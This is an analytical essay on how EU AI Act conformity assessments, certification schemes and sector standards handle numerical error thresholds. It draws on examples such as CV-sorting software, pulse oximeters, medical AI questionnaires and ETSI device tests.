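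The criterion contains no threshold. Poretschkin and colleagues explain that a minimum suited to one application would be too low or too restrictive for another. But they also mention that experts proposed minimum scores for machine translation in Germany's standardisation roadmap for AI. On a scale from 0 to 100 for similarity to a human translation, the roadmap recommended at least 35 for social media posts and 45 for medical letters. This suggests that the obstacle to setting thresholds is the breadth of the catalogue, and that a group writing criteria for one specific use could sometimes agree on a figure.

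A company can miss a target and still pass the assessment. The assessor records the deviation and may accept it at the end of the assessment if it is within reasonable limits and the company plausibly shows that a trade-off made it unavoidable. Two assessors could therefore reach different verdicts even if they agree that the company missed its target by half a point.

The catalogue also relies heavily on written explanations. Only three of its eight measures for making a system fair call for test results. Forster and colleagues describe the process as documentation-heavy, though they found it revealed missing records and unclear boundaries between parts of a system.

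### The French process certificate

According to LNE's *Certification of processes for AI*, LNE certifies how a company designs, develops and evaluates AI, and how it maintains the AI after deployment. The scheme applies to machine learning in any sector and sets no requirements for what the AI itself does. As with ISO/IEC 42001, certification follows a three-year cycle with an audit each year, but LNE's criteria cover engineering in more detail, including overfitting and label quality.

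Delaborde (2023) summarised one of the scheme's design criteria as "Acceptance criteria agreed with the customer" in the presentation *AI Processes Certification*. This sets no threshold, but it prevents the CV-sorting company from choosing one entirely alone. However, the applicants are not party to the agreement, and the customer, an employer, might accept a high rate of wrongful rejection in return for a cheaper product.

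Other criteria give an auditor more to check. The company must separate development from evaluation, and its experiments must be reproducible. An auditor can look up who built and who tested a given version, or ask an engineer to repeat a test to see whether the result is the same. The scheme also includes a product sheet for customers that covers the system's intended use, limitations and performance. An employer comparing two products would probably find that sheet more useful than the certificate.

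The consulting firm Axionable received the first certificate. ActuIA, a French news site on AI, reported at the time that LNE checks how companies do things, "not the results obtained". The audit includes the company's evaluation of its system, but a certified company could follow all four processes and still produce software that performs worse than an uncertified competitor's.

### Questions for makers of medical AI

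Notified bodies already use a questionnaire on AI to help decide whether a product meets EU medical device law, so weak answers can keep it off the market. German notified bodies developed the questionnaire, and Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, adopted it in November 2024. It covers a device's intended purpose, training data, model, testing and monitoring after sale.

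One question is whether the manufacturer has derived quantitative performance requirements from the device's intended purpose. For software that looks for fractures in X-rays, these could include the share of fractures it must find. The questionnaire does not set that share, but medical device law requires clinical evidence and a comparison with the state of the art, which gives the assessor a benchmark for the manufacturer's choice. If existing products find 90 percent of fractures, a manufacturer will struggle to justify a target of 70 percent. Recruitment has no comparable body of evidence on how often hiring tools or experienced recruiters wrongly reject people.

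The notified bodies also say that a device with AI that keeps learning in use can be certified only if the manufacturer ensures that the device stays within the limits of its original validation.

### A trial on emotion recognition

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) assessed one system using the Fraunhofer catalogue from start to finish. The system is part of RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes in response to a visitor's facial expression. It uses a webcam to distinguish anger, fear, calm and surprise.

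An earlier assessment had found faults that the researchers could not fix because nobody was developing the original software any more. They therefore rebuilt the model, tested it, improved it and assessed it again. They covered reliability and fairness, two of the catalogue's six dimensions, and left out others for lack of time.

The rebuilt original model was right about 54 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. But further tests showed that it assigned its answers an average probability of only about 27 percent, barely more than if it had given all four emotions equal probability. The training data also had no labels for race, gender or age, so nobody could check whether the model worked equally well across these groups.

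The researchers built a larger model and added a third set of photographs. They also simulated poor lighting, headscarves and hair across the face, and used another AI tool to help label people's apparent race, gender and age.

| | Rebuilt original | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable parameters | About 1,700 | More than 300,000 |
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Average confidence | 27% | 78.7% |
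| Accuracy for women and men | Not measured | 69.8% and 66.2% |
| Largest difference between racial groups | Not measured | 7.85 percentage points |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | Not measured | 45.6% |

They concluded that the improved model satisfied the catalogue on both dimensions. Its accuracy exceeded their 60 percent minimum, and they judged the differences by gender and race acceptable.

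The study is a good argument for testing. A reviewer who had read only the original documentation would have seen an accuracy figure but missed the model's uncertainty and the lack of data on different groups. Unlike many paper reviews, the exercise also led to repairs.

The final verdict is less convincing. Autischer and colleagues do not explain why the minimum is 60 percent or how large a gap between groups would have been unacceptable. The result for people over 70 is far below 60 percent, so an assessor who applied the minimum to every age group would have failed the model. Autischer and colleagues accepted this result because they could not find more photographs of older people, who are not the installation's main audience. They acknowledge that the problem would have to be solved for other uses.

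The two models' accuracy figures also come from different sets of images, so part of the improvement could be due to an easier test. Higher confidence is only an advantage if the model's accuracy justifies it. If 78.7 percent is the average over all the test images, the improved model's confidence is about ten points higher than its accuracy. A requirement that confidence match accuracy would have been better than one that rewards confidence.

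The study identifies two gaps between the exercise and legal conformity. First, the harmonised standards are unfinished, so no assessment can give a presumption of conformity with the requirements they are meant to cover. Second, the catalogue is neither a harmonised standard nor one of the AI Act's conformity assessment procedures, so completing it does not entitle a provider to sign an EU declaration of conformity.

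For emotion recognition, the first gap, the missing standards, makes the second harder to close, because providers of biometric systems need a notified body until the standards are available. If a company sold this model to employers to monitor their staff's emotions, the Act would generally prohibit that use, whatever the test results.

### Whether different assessors reach the same verdict

The emotion recognition study can't show whether assessors agree, because the same researchers improved the system and assessed it. To find out, someone would have to give several assessors the same system and documents and compare their verdicts.

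Simply counting how often they agree would be misleading. Suppose two assessors each examine the same 100 systems, pass 90 and agree on 88. That sounds impressive, but if each had passed 90 at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement between the assessors, corrected for chance, is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Each assessor failed ten systems, but only four systems failed with both. A provider whose system failed with one assessor would have a good chance of passing with the other.

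Most of the existing European trials were not designed to test whether audit results are consistent. LNE ran mock audits while developing its scheme, and Delaborde lists them without comparing the auditors' verdicts. agrifoodTEF's *Certification of AI processes by LNE* advertises the French certificate as a service available through an EU-backed network of test facilities for farming technology, not as a trial of its consistency.

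Spain selected twelve high-risk systems for a pilot sandbox in 2025, and its AI supervisory agency developed its guides from that work. Sandboxes have a legal advantage over the voluntary certificates because Article 57 of the AI Act requires market surveillance authorities and notified bodies to take a sandbox's exit report positively into account. A sandbox would also be a good place to compare assessors, since the authority could ask two of them to examine the same system without seeing each other's conclusions.

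Research on pollution shows that a precise criterion does not guarantee agreement. Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied factories in Gujarat, India, that had to have outside auditors check their emissions. The factories normally chose and paid the auditors, who tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors falsely reported compliance much less often.

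AI certifiers also depend on fees from the companies they audit. The certification rules require certifiers to manage that pressure and let accreditation bodies check on them, but auditors are not assigned at random. Having a second team repeat a sample of AI assessments would therefore be worth the cost, and it would also measure agreement between the two teams.

### Whether to certify now

An early audit can reveal that a company never recorded where its training data came from, while the engineers who collected the data still work there. A company that waits for every standard will have little time to find such gaps. It will also need most of the records from an early audit for its technical documentation and quality management system under the AI Act. Early audits also teach auditors how AI projects go wrong before anyone relies on their judgement for a legal decision.

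Customers can also benefit from certification. An engineer at the construction company Colas told LNE that certifying one of its products had reassured potential buyers. Without a certificate, an employer choosing hiring software would have to rely on the seller's claim that someone tested it.

But reassuring buyers is a problem if they misunderstand what the auditors checked, and certifiers' advertising makes such misunderstandings more likely. On its ISO/IEC 42001 page, LNE recommends combining that certificate with its own process certificate, which it describes as "reliably demonstrating the levels of performance, robustness, ethics" of AI. Delaborde states that the process certificate is not meant to certify the product, but an employer who read only LNE's page could reasonably believe that LNE had measured the software's error rate.

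The growing number of schemes adds to the confusion. Know Center's *TrustworthyAI Assessment Guideline* (2026) sets out the criteria for the Austrian research centre's voluntary "Trustworthy AI" seal. Its principles include fairness and human oversight, which the AI Act also covers, as well as economic viability and digital sovereignty, which the Act does not require of high-risk systems. A buyer would have to read the guideline to find out how much of the seal relates to the law.

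Early certification is still worthwhile for a provider that would otherwise face no outside scrutiny, especially under a scheme that tests the product. Buyers can best protect themselves by asking for more than the certificate. An employer considering the CV-sorting software could request the statement of applicability, to see whether the certificate covers that product, and the latest test report with the error rate for each age group. If the provider refuses to share the report, its management system certificate is a poor substitute.

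## Who should set the thresholds

The draft standards mostly explain how a provider should choose and test a limit, and leave the limit itself to the provider. JTC 21 could instead set limits in a horizontal standard, which applies to AI of every kind. A committee for one sector could set them for products such as medical devices, and so could a public authority.

### One company's limit or one limit for everyone

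The provider knows its own system best and can set a limit for a new product years before a committee writes a standard for it. It can also tighten the limit as soon as the technology improves. The drawback is that two providers of identical CV-sorting software can set limits that differ by a factor of ten, and only the one with the looser limit passes.

A horizontal standard would remove that difference, but no single number suits every use. Suppose JTC 21 allowed every system to miss 5 in 100 of the cases it is meant to find. Hiring software could then wrongly reject 5 in 100 qualified applicants, which may be better than recruiters manage, but a triage tool in an emergency department could also send home 5 in 100 people having a heart attack. A limit of 1 in 1,000 would make the triage tool much safer, but probably no hiring software or human recruiter could meet it.

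*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) therefore proposes two layers. Horizontal standards would define the tests and records, and leave "hooks" where sector standards, or profiles, set their own limits. For example, a horizontal standard on robustness could define tests for unfamiliar data and failure under stress. A clinical profile would use those tests and add a minimum sensitivity (the share of sick patients the tool finds) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). A rail profile would apply different limits to the same tests, so laboratories could reuse their tools and experience.

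The clinical profile would also specify how common the illness is among the patients. Where the illness is rarer, a larger share of the same tool's alarms are false, and nurses may start ignoring its alarms.

Bisconti and Galisai suggest a staged release when nobody knows the right limit yet. The CV-sorting company could start with three employers who read every rejected CV, and expand only if those employers find few mistakes.

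The proposal is less clear about who in each sector would set the thresholds. Bisconti and Galisai want the clinical profile to follow existing practice in health technology assessment. They expect the same approach to work in banking, education and public administration, but those fields have far fewer established limits to borrow.

### Assurance cases

Bisconti and Galisai would have the provider connect its claims to its evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that an assessor can follow and challenge. For the CV-sorting company, part of it might look like this:

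| Part of the argument | Example | Possible challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The software is accurate enough to rank warehouse applicants | Who decided what is enough? |
| Limit | It wrongly rejects at most 5 in 100 qualified applicants | Does a sector profile require less? |
| Evidence | It wrongly rejected 24 of 800 in a test | Does a recalculation give the same result? |
| Assumption | The test CVs resemble those of next year's applicants | How do they compare with recent applications? |
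| Remaining risk | Only 12 of the 800 had foreign qualifications | Should the company test more? |

The company would update the argument whenever it retrained the software, changed its data or sold the software for different jobs. An assessor could then see which claims a change had weakened, instead of starting again.

Assurance cases are common in the nuclear, rail and defence industries, where they have sometimes failed badly. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, treated the work as paperwork and missed the danger. The quality of an assurance case depends on how hard someone tries to find flaws in it, and the provider has little reason to try.

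An assurance case also does not supply the limit, and the company could build an equally tidy argument around a much looser one.

### Limits for medical equipment

Medical electrical equipment has had layered standards for decades. A general standard, IEC 60601-1, covers all of it, and "particular standards" add or change requirements for one type of equipment, such as defibrillators. IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2005) says the general standard should not be used alone where a particular standard exists.

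The committee responsible for the series wants particular standards to be specific and measurable, and to include a reason for each limit. Its plan for the next edition, IEC's *Architectural specification for safety standards of medical electrical equipment* (2020), tells drafters dealing with a new technology to ask clinicians what level of patient safety is acceptable and manufacturers what is feasible, but that step does not mention asking patients.

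The standard for pulse oximeters is a good test of how well this works. A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines light through a finger to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. The 2017 edition limited its error to 4 percentage points, calculated as:

√(sum of (reading − true value)² / number of readings)

Any competent laboratory can calculate this and reach the same conclusion. But the formula pools everyone's readings. Suppose 80 percent of readings come from people with light skin and are right on average, with a typical scatter of 2 points. The other 20 percent come from people with dark skin and have the same scatter, but average 3 points too high. The pooled error is √(0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 13), or 2.4 points, so the device passes. It would pass even if the laboratory tested only people with dark skin, because their error is √13, or 3.6 points.

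In 2020 Sjoding and colleagues confirmed the problem by comparing oximeter readings with blood samples from patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. When the oximeter showed a fairly normal 92 to 96 percent, the true oxygen saturation was below 88 percent in 11.7 percent of measurements on Black patients and 3.6 percent of those on white patients.

The next edition, ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (April 2026), lowers the maximum allowed error, requires more participants with a wider range of skin colours, and makes manufacturers determine how much the bias varies with skin pigmentation.

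A sector committee can therefore set a limit that assessors can check but that fails some patients for years. The fixed limit did have an advantage, because researchers could show that it was inadequate for the whole industry at once. If every manufacturer had chosen its own limit, critics would have had to challenge each one separately.

### From a general requirement to a verdict

A standard for connected consumer devices, such as cameras and smart speakers, shows how to get from a general rule to a test. Under ETSI (2020), version 2.1.1 of EN 303 645, each password on a device must be unique to that device or chosen by the user, except while the device is in its factory default state. A companion document, ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2021), also called TS 103 701, turns this rule into two test cases. For a hypothetical baby monitor, the laboratory might find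 the following:

| Test case | What the laboratory checks | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Does the manufacturer's method give every device a different password? | It generates a random password for each one | Pass |
| Device | Does the device have any password login that the manufacturer did not document? | A network scan finds a maintenance login | Fail |
| Device | Must users set their own passwords before using them? | Yes | No fault |
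| Device | Do the factory-set passwords match the documented method? | Yes | No fault |

One undocumented login fails the second test case. The monitor therefore fails the password requirement and the whole assessment.

A laboratory can also give a third verdict, "inconclusive", when it lacks the information or tools for a proper test. This verdict would be useful for AI too. An assessor who could not see where a rented language model's training data came from could record "inconclusive" instead of having to choose between pass and fail.

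The next password requirement is less definite. The laboratory has to decide whether factory-set passwords contain "obvious regularities" and whether their complexity is "appropriate", the same word the AI Act uses for accuracy. ETSI concedes that general requirements cannot provide specific criteria for every kind of product. It relies on the laboratory's experience and on certification schemes to add detail, for example on encryption.

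Germany's cybersecurity authority, which shares the initials BSI with the British standards company, found ETSI EN 303 645 and TS 103 701 too generic to assess devices against. BSI's *Amendments for Conformance Assessments based on ETSI EN 303 645/TS 103 701* adds the missing detail. ETSI's *Cyber Security for Home Gateways* (2024) is a separate test specification for one type of product.

The ETSI tests also have a weakness that could easily carry over to AI standards. If a manufacturer does not follow a recommendation, the laboratory checks only whether it gave a justification, not whether the justification is sound. A manufacturer that fails a test on a recommended feature can even withdraw its claim to have that feature, write a justification and pass on its other results. It cannot do this with mandatory requirements.

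The password rule is also an easy case, because a password is either unique or not. A rule on error rates is harder because somebody has to decide what rate is tolerable.

### Limits that a committee should not set

Gornet and Maxwell argue that standards should not set thresholds that concern fundamental rights. A standard may describe several ways to measure fairness, but regulators and judges should choose between them and decide how large a gap is tolerable and how much accuracy to give up for fairness. A limit on unfairness would in effect permit some discrimination, and a company could stop improving its software once it was "fair enough".

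They also show that choosing a measure is itself a value judgement, using the measures that the US standards institute NIST has proposed for face recognition. Suppose one system makes 3 false matches per 10,000 comparisons in each of four groups, while another makes 1 in three groups and 9 in the fourth. Both average 3. Dividing the worst group's rate by the best group's would reveal the difference, but that ratio is unstable. If the best group's rate fell from 1 to 0.5, the ratio would double from 9 to 18, although no group was worse off.

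Gornet and Maxwell's argument is convincing against any limit used to declare a system lawful. But if the standard sets no limit, the provider's own limit applies until somebody sues and a court can decide. Gornet and Maxwell themselves doubt that a provider should assess its product's risks to fundamental rights without outside oversight.

One solution is to set a limit that systems must meet, without treating those that meet it as lawful. For example, CV-sorting software could fail a standard if it wrongly rejected qualified older applicants more than twice as often as younger ones. A remark in Annex ZA could add that a smaller gap gives no presumption that the software is lawful, so an applicant could still sue if the ratio were 1.5.

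Gornet and Maxwell also consider it nearly impossible to set performance limits for AI, because AI is probabilistic and its results depend on the situation and the training data. The point about probability is weak, because pulse oximeters also make errors that laboratories can only measure statistically. The dependence on situation and training data is a stronger objection, and a good reason to set limits separately for each use.

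### Limits from a public authority

A public authority has a better claim than a private committee to decide who should bear the risk of mistakes. The European Commission has already set performance limits for diagnostic tests. In its 2022 common specifications, it required laboratory tests that screen blood donations for HIV antibodies to clear at least 99.5 percent of uninfected donors. Manufacturers have to demonstrate this on at least 5,000 donations.

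Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission could do the same for hiring software if the standards fail. Representatives of the member states would vote on the limit. The European Parliament would not, but people who objected to the limit would at least know which institution was responsible for it.

But the Commission could draw on decades of experience with HIV tests, and a donor either has the virus or does not. Recruiters often disagree about who is qualified. To set an official limit for hiring software, the Commission would first have to define "qualified", and it has no particular expertise in that.

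### What limits cost small companies

Some in industry see advantages in numerical thresholds. For *European AI Standards* (2025), Kilian, Jäck and Ebel interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI, including start-ups. The paper favours standards that set a required result over those that prescribe a method, at least for some requirements, because companies can then find the cheapest or most innovative way to comply. Kilian has an interest in the outcome, since he runs a company that tests AI and sits on the board of Germany's AI association, but the argument is sound because a start-up with an unusual design can meet an error limit more easily than a rule about how to build its model.

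The companies' main complaints were about cost, time and influence. Kilian and colleagues estimated that a standard costs €100 to €300, so buying the roughly 35 planned for the AI Act could cost €3,500 to €10,500. They estimated that companies need at least 12 months to implement the standards. They also found that large companies, many of them American, dominate the committees, which makes small firms wary of any threshold a committee might set.

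Sector profiles would add more documents to read. The medical equipment series has grown to more than 100 documents, and IEC admits that they are hard for companies to implement and for committees to maintain. IEC also warns that patients and insurers eventually pay for each new requirement.

For a small AI company, testing may cost more than the documents. Showing that a system fails no more than 1 time in 1,000 takes about 3,000 test cases without a failure. If two recruiters had to label each CV, at a combined cost of €10 per CV, the labelling would cost €30,000 before the company had fixed any faults. A shared set of test CVs would cut this cost considerably.

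A limit can also become outdated, as the one for oximeters did. Committees could reduce this problem by setting a review date when they publish a limit, and by keeping the test method separate from the limit so that they can change the number without rewriting the rest of the standard.

### The sector standards that exist

M/613 permits standards for particular sectors and expressly allows them for the biometric uses in point 1 of Annex III. The European Commission also asks CEN and CENELEC to take account of ETSI's work when they prepare sector specifications. The Commission promises specific rules for sector specifications on human oversight and accuracy. The accuracy section mentions metrics and "suitably defined levels" for certain systems, but the oversight section contains no rules for sector specifications. JTC 21 may therefore write a recruitment standard with an error limit, but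 M/613 does not require it to.

In March 2025 Kilian and colleagues found that most sectors had no established AI standard. The table combines the examples they gave with later developments:

| Field | What exists or is planned | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | BS 30440, a British framework for validating healthcare AI, and the notified bodies' questionnaire | Neither gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act |
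| Machinery | AI requirements that the Commission must add to machinery law by August 2028 | Manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards until machinery has its own |
| Biometrics | ISO/IEC 19795, a series on measuring error rates | M/613 allows a European standard, but JTC 21's main drafts do not include one |
| Finance | Governance rules in financial services law | Kilian and colleagues name no AI standard |
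| Road vehicles | ISO/PAS 8800, on the safety of AI in vehicles | A later edition could include the AI Act's requirements |
| Aviation | SAE ARP6983, on developing and approving AI for aircraft | Still a draft in March 2025 |

Regulated products will probably get more sector standards first, because the Commission's new duty to request standards for joint compliance covers toys and medical devices but not recruitment or credit scoring.

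### Who would write and pay for the rest

Medical device makers have good reasons to pay for standards. They need a standard to get most products through a notified body's assessment, and they already have committees to write it. ISO and IEC committees jointly wrote the new oximeter standard, in collaboration with a CEN committee.

Makers of CV-sorting software have much less reason to pay for standards work. They assess their own products whether or not a standard exists, so a strict error limit would add work without sparing them an outside assessment. Job applicants would benefit most from such a limit, but they have no organisation that could send experts to meetings for three years. Trade unions and equality bodies could represent them if someone covered the cost.

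M/613 contains no budget, but Regulation 1025/2012 allows the EU to fund the development of standards that support its laws. Public money would be especially useful for gathering evidence, since a committee cannot set a sensible limit without knowing how well recruiters do the same task. If five recruiters each spent five minutes on each of the same 1,000 CVs, the work would take about 417 hours, or ten weeks of one person's time. This study would be cheap, but it would show only how often recruiters disagree. To learn how many rejected applicants would have been good at the job, researchers would need employers willing to hire some of them.
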